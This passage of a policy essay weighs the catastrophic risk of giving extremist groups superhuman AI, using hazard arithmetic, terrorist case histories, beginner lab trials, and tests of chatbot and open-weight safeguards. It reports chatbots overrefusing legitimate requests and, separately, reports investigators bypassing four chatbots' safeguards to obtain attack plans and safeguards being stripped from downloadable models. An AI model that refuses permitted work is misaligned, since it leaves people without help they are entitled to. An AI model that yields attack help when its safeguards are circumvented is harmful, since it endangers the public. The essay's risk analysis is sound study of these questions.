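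Groups also want different things. If only one of the 100 groups wants mass death, with a *p* of 0.1 percent, and the others have a *p* of zero, the risk over a century is 9.5 percent. But a group that wants mass death may well have a higher *p*. Sotos describes the extreme case, in which someone learns the technology specifically to end civilisation and is certain to use it, so everyone else's restraint makes no difference.

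Uncertainty about *p* also changes the answer. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 percent for every group or zero for every group. The average is 0.05 percent, which the formula turns into a 92 percent risk for 100 groups over fifty years. The correct answer is about 50 percent, because there is no danger in half of the cases. Uncertainty about a single value that applies to all actors therefore makes survival more likely. Sotos claims that letting *P* vary around its average can only make survival less likely, which is true of known differences between actors but not of this kind of uncertainty.

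The formula also treats any catastrophe as the end, although societies can survive many disasters and learn from them. Suppose a large attack happens about once every ten years, and one in ten is bad enough to end civilisation. If nothing changes, the chance that civilisation ends within a century is about 63 percent. If society instead makes attacks half as frequent after each one it survives, the average wait grows from 10 years to 20, then to 40 and 80. There are then about three attacks in the century instead of ten, and the chance falls to about 27 percent. Learning more than halves the risk in this example, but it can't help if the first attack is fatal.

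Survival can also be a very low standard. Sotos cites an earlier model by Cooper in which 10 billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. Humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before extinction, but there would be about a thousand releases in the first year. Most of the 8,000 years would have to pass with so few survivors that hardly any of them were attackers.

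### If the danger shrinks

The most important assumption may be that the danger stays the same from year to year. The hazard rate is the chance that a disaster happens in a given period, such as a year, if it hasn't happened already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about losing control of AI, uses a rule for hazards that change. If *H* is the sum of the hazards for all the periods, the chance of a disaster is about 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is roughly 2.718. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a chance of about 11 percent.

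If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls by a tenth every year, *H* is 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 and so on, which never exceeds 0.1. The risk over all future time is therefore a little under 10 percent. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk reaches 63 percent after a century and keeps rising towards 100 percent.

| Hazard in the first year | Fall in the hazard each year | Total risk over all time |
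| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | about 63% |
| 1% | 10% | just under 10% |
| 10% | 10% | about 64% |
| 10% | 50% | about 19% |

The hazard also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on. The yearly hazard approaches zero, but the chance that a disaster has occurred reaches 50 percent after 99 years and 90 percent after 891, and it keeps rising toward 100 percent. Showing that the world would gradually become safer is therefore not enough to defend broad access.

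*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which presents an economic model of disasters that would end civilisation, gives a reason why the hazard might fall quickly. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. In the model, the hazard depends on the level of technology and on the share of possible consumption that people choose. Suppose the hazard is proportional to technology and to the square of that share. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard doubles. If they go on consuming the same amount as before, which is now half of what is possible, the hazard is 2 × ¼, half of what it was. The hazard can therefore rise at first, while people are poor and put consumption first, and fall later, when they are richer and give up more consumption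 for safety.

The model shows how the hazard could fall, but it assumes a planner who can buy safety for the whole world. Extremists would spend their growing wealth on getting round the planner's measures, and poor countries might not be able to pay for their share until much later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, without much argument, that a safe period will follow a dangerous one. They answer with a model of good policy rather than evidence that governments will adopt it.

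History gives some support to the hopeful view. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that individuals have gained much more power over the past four centuries while violence between people has declined. He attributes this to better institutions, cooperation and shared norms, which have improved safety faster than technology has added danger. But he doubts that this will continue without much work, because superhuman AI could speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap methods by which a small group could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom adds that a dangerous period might never end, since some weapons may have no affordable defence.

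If better technology will eventually lower the hazard, getting there sooner may be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress reduces total risk because less time is spent at each dangerous level. Stopping would not be safe, because the present hazard would continue forever. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of staying at a given level of technology from the danger of each new advance, such as training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows. Going faster doesn't make the advances themselves less dangerous, and it leaves less time for research that could make later ones safer. The case for speed also assumes that protection against extremists improves along with AI, but slow repairs could prevent that.

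### Nobody has measured *p*

Small risks add up to near certainty if they are numerous and don't shrink, but this arithmetic can't show how small the risks are. Lowering *p* from one in a thousand to one in a million, both of which sound tiny, cuts the total risk from near certainty to 1 percent.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament to derive yearly rates of genetically engineered pandemics. The current rate is 0.04 percent based on forecasts by superforecasters, who have an excellent record of prediction, and 0.18 percent based on forecasts by specialists. Over a century, these rates would give risks of about 4 and 17 percent. The paper also allows for a more dangerous period after 2030, followed by long-run rates of 0.05 and 0.13 percent. So neither group's forecasts imply that the hazard eventually falls to zero, although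 many of these pandemics would be survivable. The rates are for the whole world, so they are not values of *p* for a single group, and they are based on judgement rather than a count of past events.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the danger is growing. In his blog post on Bostrom's paper, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that nobody has shown him a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, germs or hacking. He also warns against reasoning from very unlikely but extreme cases. His request for data is fair. AISI's recent tests show a steep rise in what AI can do on simulated networks, but they don't measure how much harm small groups have done with it.

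A lack of past disasters is weak evidence about methods that nobody has discovered yet. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand, with an atmosphere in which ordinary fires can't burn. Its inhabitants would never see a fire, and would find the idea absurd, until somebody learned enough chemistry to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen also describes the opposite, a "Friendly World" where any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Before the discovery, the magnesium planet could have the same peaceful history as a friendly one.

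Even a long peaceful period in which extremists had the means to cause a catastrophe would leave *p* very uncertain. Suppose that 100 groups had superhuman AI for fifty years without causing one. If *p* were 0.06 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of such a record, so it would be reasonable to conclude that *p* was probably lower. But to rule out a *p* above one in a million with the same confidence, the 100 groups would have to remain peaceful for about 30,000 years. Similarly, to show by experience alone that defences stop 99.99 percent of attempts, we would need to see them stop about 30,000 in a row. Nobody can wait for records that long, so any useful estimate of *p* has to come from evidence about why groups attack, what they try and where they fail.

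## What have violent groups done with the means they had?

No extremist group has killed a million people in one attack. Some groups choose not to, because killing on that scale would ruin what they are fighting for. Others may be stopped only by a lack of ability. Superhuman AI would give them much of that ability, so the record is reassuring only to the extent that groups have held back by choice.

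The absence of catastrophes can't show which explanation is right. If each group that wanted mass death had a 0.1 percent chance of achieving it during the past fifty years, the chance of no catastrophe was 99.8 percent with two such groups and 95 percent with fifty. Fifty years without a catastrophe were therefore likely either way. If AI then raises each group's chance to 10 percent over the next fifty years, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent with two groups and over 99 percent with fifty. Groups' past attempts, and how they used the weapons they had, are better evidence of what they want.

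### Holding back by choice

On a Saturday morning in June 1996, the Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, set off a large truck bomb in central Manchester's shopping district. Callers had warned of the bomb about ninety minutes earlier, and the police evacuated some 75,000 people. The blast injured more than 200 people and killed nobody.

The IRA had a weapon that could have killed hundreds, but it phoned a warning first. It wanted to make the conflict expensive for the British government, and a massacre would have repelled the sympathisers in Ireland and the United States it relied on. Two years later, a breakaway group called the Real IRA bombed the town of Omagh, killing 29 people after confusing warnings. Amid public fury, the group declared a ceasefire within a month.

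This kind of restraint has limits. The Provisional IRA still killed about 1,700 people over three decades, and the Real IRA later went back to bombing. AI might also weaken this restraint. A group worries about offending its supporters partly because it needs their money, shelter and silence. If AI raised the money and did the planning, the leaders could risk offending more people, unless they hoped to govern those people one day.

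A lone expert may hold back too. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading government researcher on biological weapons, who died before any trial. In some of the letters the sender told the reader to take penicillin, so he or she may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. If the FBI was right, a man with very rare skills and access killed fewer people than many untrained gunmen have. This is a single disputed case, but there are hardly any others in which the attacker already had the knowledge that AI might one day give everyone.

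### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried hard to kill on a large scale and mostly failed. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a war would soon destroy the existing world and that his followers would survive it. He also wanted ordinary power, and in 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament and all lost. Aum was therefore more like the player who expects to survive in a shelter, and so has less to fear from the end of the world, than like C in the three-player game, who wants everyone dead.

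Few violent groups have had better means than the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruited some of Japan's best science students. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) examines how the cult developed its weapons. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led the project for the Center for a New American Security. His team interviewed key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

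The biological programme failed, although it had money and trained people. Danzig said at the report's launch that this was partly because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The report found that chemical weapons were the more accessible option for terrorists.

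Aum's chemical weapons did kill people. In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight. The police first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the victims, and Aum stayed free to attack again. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The leaders had learned that a police raid was coming and hoped to disrupt it, so the attack also fits the earlier example of a group that strikes because it expects to be attacked.

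Thirteen deaths is a low toll for an attack on crowded trains by such a rich organisation. Optimists can fairly conclude that money, scientists and determination are not enough to kill on a large scale. But almost the only thing that held Aum back was its inability to kill more people. After the Matsumoto attack, it knew what its weapons did to people and had nine months to stop, but it attacked the trains anyway.

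A superhuman adviser could have given Aum knowledge it lacked and caught mistakes that loyal followers didn't notice or didn't dare to mention. It is much less certain that it could have supplied hands-on skill. Aum is also weak evidence for a general rule, because NTI stresses that there are few cases to reason from, and the best recollections of this one come from prisoners describing events from many years before.

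### The Islamic State

Unlike Aum, which worked in secret in a country at peace, the Islamic State held territory and was fighting a war. At its height it had around 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Its predecessor, al-Qaida in Iraq, had added chlorine to bombs in 2006 and 2007. The explosions killed people but the gas apparently did not, and American forces killed or captured many of those responsible. The Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi troops and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, which was weak compared with what armies used in the First World War.

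The group used poison whenever it could and showed little sign of holding back by choice. It fell short because its weapons were poor and its enemies kept attacking the people who made them. Controlling territory gave the group money and space but also made it easier to find.

The Islamic State was willing to poison enemy soldiers, but it had a strong reason not to start a pandemic. Its leaders wanted to run a state, and a contagious disease would have spread to the people they taxed and to their own fighters, while gas released on a battlefield mostly stays there. The group's use of gas therefore doesn't show that it would have used any weapon at all. It also had little reason to put more effort into poison, because ordinary guns and bombs served its purposes better than gas did.

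### What Boko Haram members say about AI

None of these groups had modern AI, but Boko Haram does. Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, has asked former members how they used it. She spoke to 27 of them in northeast Nigeria in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. She conducted 57 interviews, all face to face, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who last worked with the groups in 2024. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, and she told France 24 that people needed a lot of trust before they would talk (carried in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*).

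The former members said that both of Boko Haram's rival factions used well-known chatbots before, during and after attacks. They asked for help with captured weapons, explosives, tactics and avoiding detection, and they studied why attacks had failed. Some questions would look harmless out of context, such as how to get a motorcycle across a trench, but the trenches were around military bases. One former fighter recalled that the group used to send 200 men and once lost 60 of them, and that it learned with the help of AI that sending 20 could make more sense.

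How the factions organised their use of AI may matter more than any single answer they got from it. HSToday reports that both had dedicated AI units, which managed paid accounts and passed advice to commanders. Foreign jihadists, including people linked to the Islamic State, had trained selected commanders in person and stayed available for help, including when a chatbot refused a request. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions up the chain of command. A faction therefore doesn't lose the skill when one member dies or leaves, and its leaders decide what the skill is used for.

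Juelich found no use of AI at the level of a catastrophic mass-casualty attack. Boko Haram has killed a great many people with ordinary weapons, and it has used AI to support that kind of violence. But its restraint doesn't seem to be entirely by choice. HSToday reports that some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some told Juelich the group had considered them in the past. According to ADF Magazine, neither of the group's factions has been able to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The interviews suggest that at least some members want such a weapon, but they can't show how many leaders would use one if they had it.

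Mohammed (2026) notes in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the study rests mainly on the interviews, without forensic evidence or the AI companies' records to check them against. Former members may exaggerate to seem important or play down their own part. They may also credit AI with improvements that came from practice. One told Juelich that the group believed AI "knows everything", which is evidence that the group was enthusiastic about AI, not that AI gave it good advice. According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

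Members' accounts of how their groups organised the use of AI deserve more trust than their accounts of what it achieved. A member can easily misjudge whether AI made a bomb more powerful, but is less likely to imagine a training course or a team with its own laptops. People from two rival factions described similar arrangements, which makes it less likely that they invented them together. Organisations also don't usually keep paying for a tool they find useless.

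Juelich gives another example in which AI may have replaced a scarce specialist. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used an AI coding tool instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket, though they still needed the rocket itself.

### Gradual change, on both sides

Terrorism researchers mostly expect AI to make familiar kinds of violence easier rather than create new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) predict that AI will make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier, but won't transform terrorism overnight. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, called AI a "force multiplier" in the France 24 report and thought new types of attack less likely.

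Extremist groups tend to stick to familiar methods. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a Brazilian magazine's summary of the CSIS analysis, reports that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. These methods are cheap and effective. Experimenting takes time and money, and gives the police and informers more chances to discover the group. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, also question the common view that extremists adopt every new technology quickly and skilfully.

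*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, which appeared in May 2026, went further. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the same title, there was limited evidence that AI had significantly improved what terrorists could do, and many of the feared threats remained hypothetical. Juelich's report, which came out two months later, weakens the claim that AI has been useful mainly for propaganda, although the extra capability it describes is still unmeasured.

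The argument from conservatism also applies better to exotic weapons than to AI. The same article says that terrorists like technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and chatbots fit that description. A group that prefers guns because they are reliable may still want to kill as many people as it can. If superhuman AI made a far deadlier method equally reliable, the preference for reliability would no longer protect anyone. The forecast of gradual change seems sound for groups that use AI as it was in 2024 or 2025. It is weaker for a scenario in which AI outperforms every human expert, which these researchers did not set out to judge.

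Byman and Subrahmanian expect governments to gain as well. According to Exame, intelligence agencies already use machine learning to search large datasets and predict likely targets. Governments can also use AI to connect records across separate databases, track money and travel, and monitor social media for signs of recruitment. This should raise *q*, the chance in the earlier formula that a group is identified and punished, and it may let the police stop a plot before anyone gets hurt.

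Byman and Subrahmanian worry that this gain comes with a risk of mistakes and a loss of privacy. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 100 plotters. A system that spots 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. The list would be very useful to detectives, who could start with 10,000 names instead of 10 million. But arresting everyone on it would be a disaster for the government, because people who expect punishment whatever they do are harder to deter.

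### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best available experiment on how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work, so it bears on how much AI would have helped Aum. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without a teacher, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

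Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did slightly worse, rather than better as people fear, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to rate its help lower, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

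So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, that would have been twice as many as in the internet group, but the difference could still easily have been due to chance. Other results slightly favor the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So AI of that generation probably helped a little, and almost certainly did not turn beginners into experts.

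AI's effect looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The contrast fits Danzig's point about bacteria, since AI can tell people what to do much more easily than it can give them hands-on skill.

A real group in 2027 might do better than the students. AI has improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025. The students had four hours of training in using AI, whereas Boko Haram's selected commanders had repeated sessions and helpers they could go back to. A group can also divide the work, keep trying for years, and recruit people with laboratory experience, as Aum did.

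A group also needs only one member to succeed. Nine of the 153 participants, about 6 percent, finished the core tasks. If twenty beginners each independently had that chance, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one would finish. A success rate of 5 or 6 percent, with or without AI, therefore shouldn't be taken as protection.

But the students had advantages that an extremist group would lack. They were given a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to hide their work from the police. The tasks also modelled only one part of the work, and someone who completed them would still be far from having a weapon. The trial is decent evidence that AI in 2025 had not removed the practical barrier for beginners working alone, but we can't use it to predict what a superhuman system would do for an organised group.

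### How many groups would be willing?

Very few of the many violent groups of the past half-century have seriously tried to cause mass death with unusual weapons, which is the best evidence for optimism about motives. Most groups want land, power, revenge on particular enemies or a place in history, and they can't achieve these goals unless some people survive. Predictions that ignored this have done badly. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists in the years after Aum's attack expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Twenty-five years after the attack, no such catastrophe had happened.

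A small number of violent groups have been willing to pursue weapons of mass destruction. Aum tried repeatedly. Al-Qaida's leaders wanted a nuclear weapon, and before the September 11 attacks Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who shared his views. Bin Laden later claimed to have nuclear and chemical weapons as a deterrent, but the nuclear claim was almost certainly a bluff.

The rarity of attempts to kill millions is weaker evidence about motives than it appears, because groups seldom attempt what they think is hopeless. A leader who would like to kill millions but can't see how may buy rifles instead, and historians will then count the group among those that never tried. Better AI could prompt such groups to try, even if their motives stayed the same.

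The risk depends heavily on how many groups have held back from mass killing only because it looked impossible. To use invented numbers, suppose that 2 in every 1,000 extremist groups would attempt it under present conditions. Among 100 groups with superhuman AI, there would then be an 18 percent chance that at least one was willing. If another 18 in every 1,000 would attempt it once it looked possible, the chance rises to 87 percent.

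A group's patience matters as well as its willingness. Homeland Security Newswire's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State Are Both Adopting AI* compared the two movements' propaganda, guides and strategic writings. It found that al-Qaida is more deliberate and thinks in decades, while the Islamic State wants visible results quickly. An impatient group would probably use a superhuman adviser to carry out more of the attacks it already knows. A patient one could have the adviser work for years while attracting little attention. Al-Qaida also has political goals that it could not achieve by killing everyone, so its patience is less alarming than the same patience would be in a successor to Aum.

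## Can we assume that extremists will never get it?

The quickest way to dismiss the problem is to assume that nobody would give a violent extremist group superhuman AI. No company wants such a group as a customer, and helping one is a crime in most countries. If a successor to Aum could never get the AI, it would hardly matter whether threats or defences could stop the group from using it.

Under a policy of access for everyone, an extremist group can get the AI the same way a school or a bakery does, by opening an account or downloading a file. No one has to decide to give the group access. Keeping it out requires someone to check who the users are and turn some of them away, and then the policy is no longer quite access for everyone.

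### One account is enough

Suppose a company rejects 95 percent of the extremists who try to sign up, judging each application independently. If twenty members of a group apply, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. That member can pass answers to the others, much as Boko Haram's AI units reportedly did. A new recruit with no criminal record also looks to the company like any other customer.

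Companies therefore also rely on safeguards meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests from any user. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested these safeguards in spring 2026 and released the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its investigators asked two popular chatbots for help with a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and another two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) resisted at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators used common techniques to get around the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

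After consulting experts and visiting sites, GAO judged the plans "largely viable", though they contained mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one plan gave a date when its target event was not taking place, and other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that the investigators put the plans together partly from outside sources and their own experience. A less experienced user might therefore have done worse.

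It is also unclear how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. It says its tests took hours and that such planning would otherwise take weeks or months, but nobody measured that difference. When Anthropic asked whether AI had any advantage over an ordinary internet search, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work.

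The tests are better evidence on whether a determined user can get past the safeguards. All four safeguards failed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, but if each safeguard had had an even chance of holding, all four would fail only about one time in sixteen. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

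Newer models may be harder to misuse. OpenAI told GAO that it had given GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 earlier responses, and that the new model generally refused more of them. Nobody outside the company has verified this. GAO had concluded a year earlier, in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), that no current system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. A company that runs its own chatbot can at least fix a weakness for all its users at once.

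### Falling costs

A company can turn a customer away, but it can't stop other people from learning to build a similar system, and doing so gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how this spreads a capability from the first developers to everyone else. In the paper's model, an AI system's performance depends on how much a developer spends on computing to train it, how many calculations each dollar buys, and how well the training method uses them. Better chips and methods let more people afford to train a system of a given quality (the access effect), and they give developers who keep spending the same amount a better system (the performance effect).

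Suppose it costs $100 million to train a system with some dangerous skill, and that this cost falls tenfold every year. The rate is only illustrative.

| Years from now | Cost of the original capability | What $100 million buys, valued at today's prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 2 | $1 million | $10 billion |
| 3 | $100,000 | $100 billion |
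| 4 | $10,000 | $1 trillion |

After four years, a group with $10,000 can train a system that only a large company could afford at the start. By then, a company that still spends $100 million can train one that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The company still gets 10,000 times as much as the group because it spends 10,000 times as much.

Costs fell more slowly in the real examples that Pilz and colleagues give. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of a little under fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, or a little over threefold less a year. At these rates, going from $100 million to $10,000 would take seven or eight years instead of four. Both examples are old, and neither shows how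 quickly the cost of superhuman AI would fall.

This model gives some support to Zuckerberg's hope that defenders will stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders' advantage may even grow, because the biggest spenders have raised their budgets faster than everyone else and may keep some discoveries secret. The leaders will probably find dangerous capabilities first, and can use the time before they spread to build defences against them.

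But having the better AI doesn't always protect the defender. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attack so heavily that even a superior model is little help. They also point out that performance can reach a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement hardly matters. Similarly, once an AI's advice is good enough for a dangerous project to succeed, it could remain good enough even as the leader's AI improves.

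The model's main input is computing, although Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that training an advanced system also takes talented researchers. Twenty people in hiding are therefore unlikely to train a leading AI system, even if training becomes much cheaper, but they won't need to if someone else trains one and publishes it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People who download it don't have to pay for its training because the developer already has, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

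Open models lag behind the best closed ones, but perhaps not by much. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found that some downloadable models without safeguards were only months behind the leaders, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. How much a few months matter depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February for hacking, a model four months behind can complete tasks about 55 percent as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind about 36 percent as long. These are large gaps in a contest between two AIs, but the follower still reaches any fixed level of ability four or seven months after the leader.

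A person who downloads a model can alter it, including the parts that make it refuse harmful requests. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the director of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark argues that the safeguards on all open-weight models can probably be removed, which could make a release catastrophically irreversible. A developer that regrets a release can publish a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

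For the second edition of its benchmark, in October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism tested the safeguards of 162 models with 627 questions that a terrorist would need to answer to carry out an attack, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. About three in five of the 134 models it ranked failed, which means that they gave at least one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently. Only two models, both made by Anthropic, passed.

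A single bad answer was enough for a chatbot to fail, so the failures don't mean that most chatbots help terrorists freely. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026), a Czech report on the benchmark, gives the average rates. Standard models gave usable answers to 1.9 percent of the questions when the user openly stated a terrorist purpose, and to 16.9 percent when the user claimed to be doing security research. Thirteen models with altered safeguards answered between 87 and 92 percent. On a list of 627 questions, that would be about 12, 106 and at least 545 answers.

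Unaltered open models scored about as well as closed ones, so the difference was not due to carelessness by their developers. One of Meta's smaller models from 2024 scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after someone removed its safeguards. Altered copies of popular models usually appear online less than three days after release, so the original safeguards give defenders very little extra time.

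Hugging Face, which hosts many of these copies, objects to treating them all as harmful. Its head of machine learning and society, Yacine Jernite, told CBS News that refusals also block useful work. After the July break-in, advanced closed models misclassified the company's questions as an attempted attack and refused to help, so the company turned to Chinese open-weight models.

The benchmark measures whether a model gives users what they ask for, not whether they could act on the answer. A small model that answers every question may answer many of them badly. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the first edition, in July, found about a third of responses from 27 models usable. That result shouldn't be compared with the second edition's to judge progress, because the two editions used different sets of models and questions.

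### Little confirmed use so far

Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models covered by its October report, with the exception of an extremist chatbot that a self-described National Socialist had made by giving one of the models a persona and then offered for sale. If models without safeguards were as useful to terrorists as their high answer rates suggest, we might expect to see more of them in real plots by now.

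Other evidence points to wider use of AI by extremists in general. Tech Against Terrorism's July report identified 30 AI-assisted terrorist plots that killed more than 70 people in total. One was a car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. An engineer in the cell had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites findings that the Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted the use of AI. Researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security told members of Congress in April that extremists were increasingly using models without safeguards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

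These findings may be compatible, because the October statement is about particular models and the July cases include ordinary chatbots. The death toll also shows only that people used AI before an attack, not that the attack depended on it. For example, the engineer in New Delhi might have managed with YouTube alone.

Investigators are also more likely to discover that someone used a company's chatbot than a model on their own laptop. The company has records of the chatbot's use, and may notice something suspicious or hand the records to the police. Without such records, use of a model on a laptop may be discovered only when the police seize the laptop. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that no group is using these models, though it does suggest that their use is not yet widespread.

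### What a group with the model would still lack

A defender of broad access can accept all this and still reply that having a model is very different from having unlimited capability. A group may still lack computing power, skilled people, materials and secrecy. These obstacles are the best reason to think that access would not lead straight to catastrophe, but it matters how long each would last.

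The cost of computing power is probably the obstacle that shrinks most predictably. Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train it, but still has to run it. Small models can run on a laptop, and LBC reports that one altered copy could run on a phone, but a large team of superhuman agents would need far more computing power. Suppose running such a team for a year costs $1 million and a group has $10,000. The group would have to wait two years if the cost falls tenfold every year, or four years if it falls tenfold every two years. Running costs might fall at a different rate from training costs, though, and the group could raise or steal more money. AI may help it do that, and may also make computing more efficient.

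AI has a more mixed effect on the need for skilled people. It already replaces some of the computer work that programmers and planners do. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at GAO, said that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user, but he expects more capable agents to carry out further steps that chatbots can only plan. Laboratory work is harder to replace, as the trial with 153 beginners showed. Nobody has repeated that trial with the AI of late 2026, so it is unclear how many years of delay the need for hands-on skill would add.

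A lack of materials may hold a group back the longest. A better model doesn't create any, and a government that controls them well can keep a group from getting them indefinitely. An AI agent could help a group search for suppliers, but the suppliers can still refuse to sell. But an attack carried out entirely by computer may need no materials beyond the computers themselves.

AI could make it easier or harder for groups to stay hidden, since it helps both them and the investigators looking for them. The delay could vary widely, because a group may remain hidden for a decade or lose everything in a week.

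If a group can work on these obstacles at the same time, the longest delay determines when it will be ready. Suppose it needs two years to afford the computing, three to acquire the skills and ten to obtain the materials. It will be ready in ten years. If AI cuts the time for the skills to three months, the group will still need ten years. But if it then switches to an attack that needs no special materials, it will be ready in two years, when it can afford the computing. AI can therefore remove several obstacles with little visible effect until a group finds a plan that avoids the longest delay.

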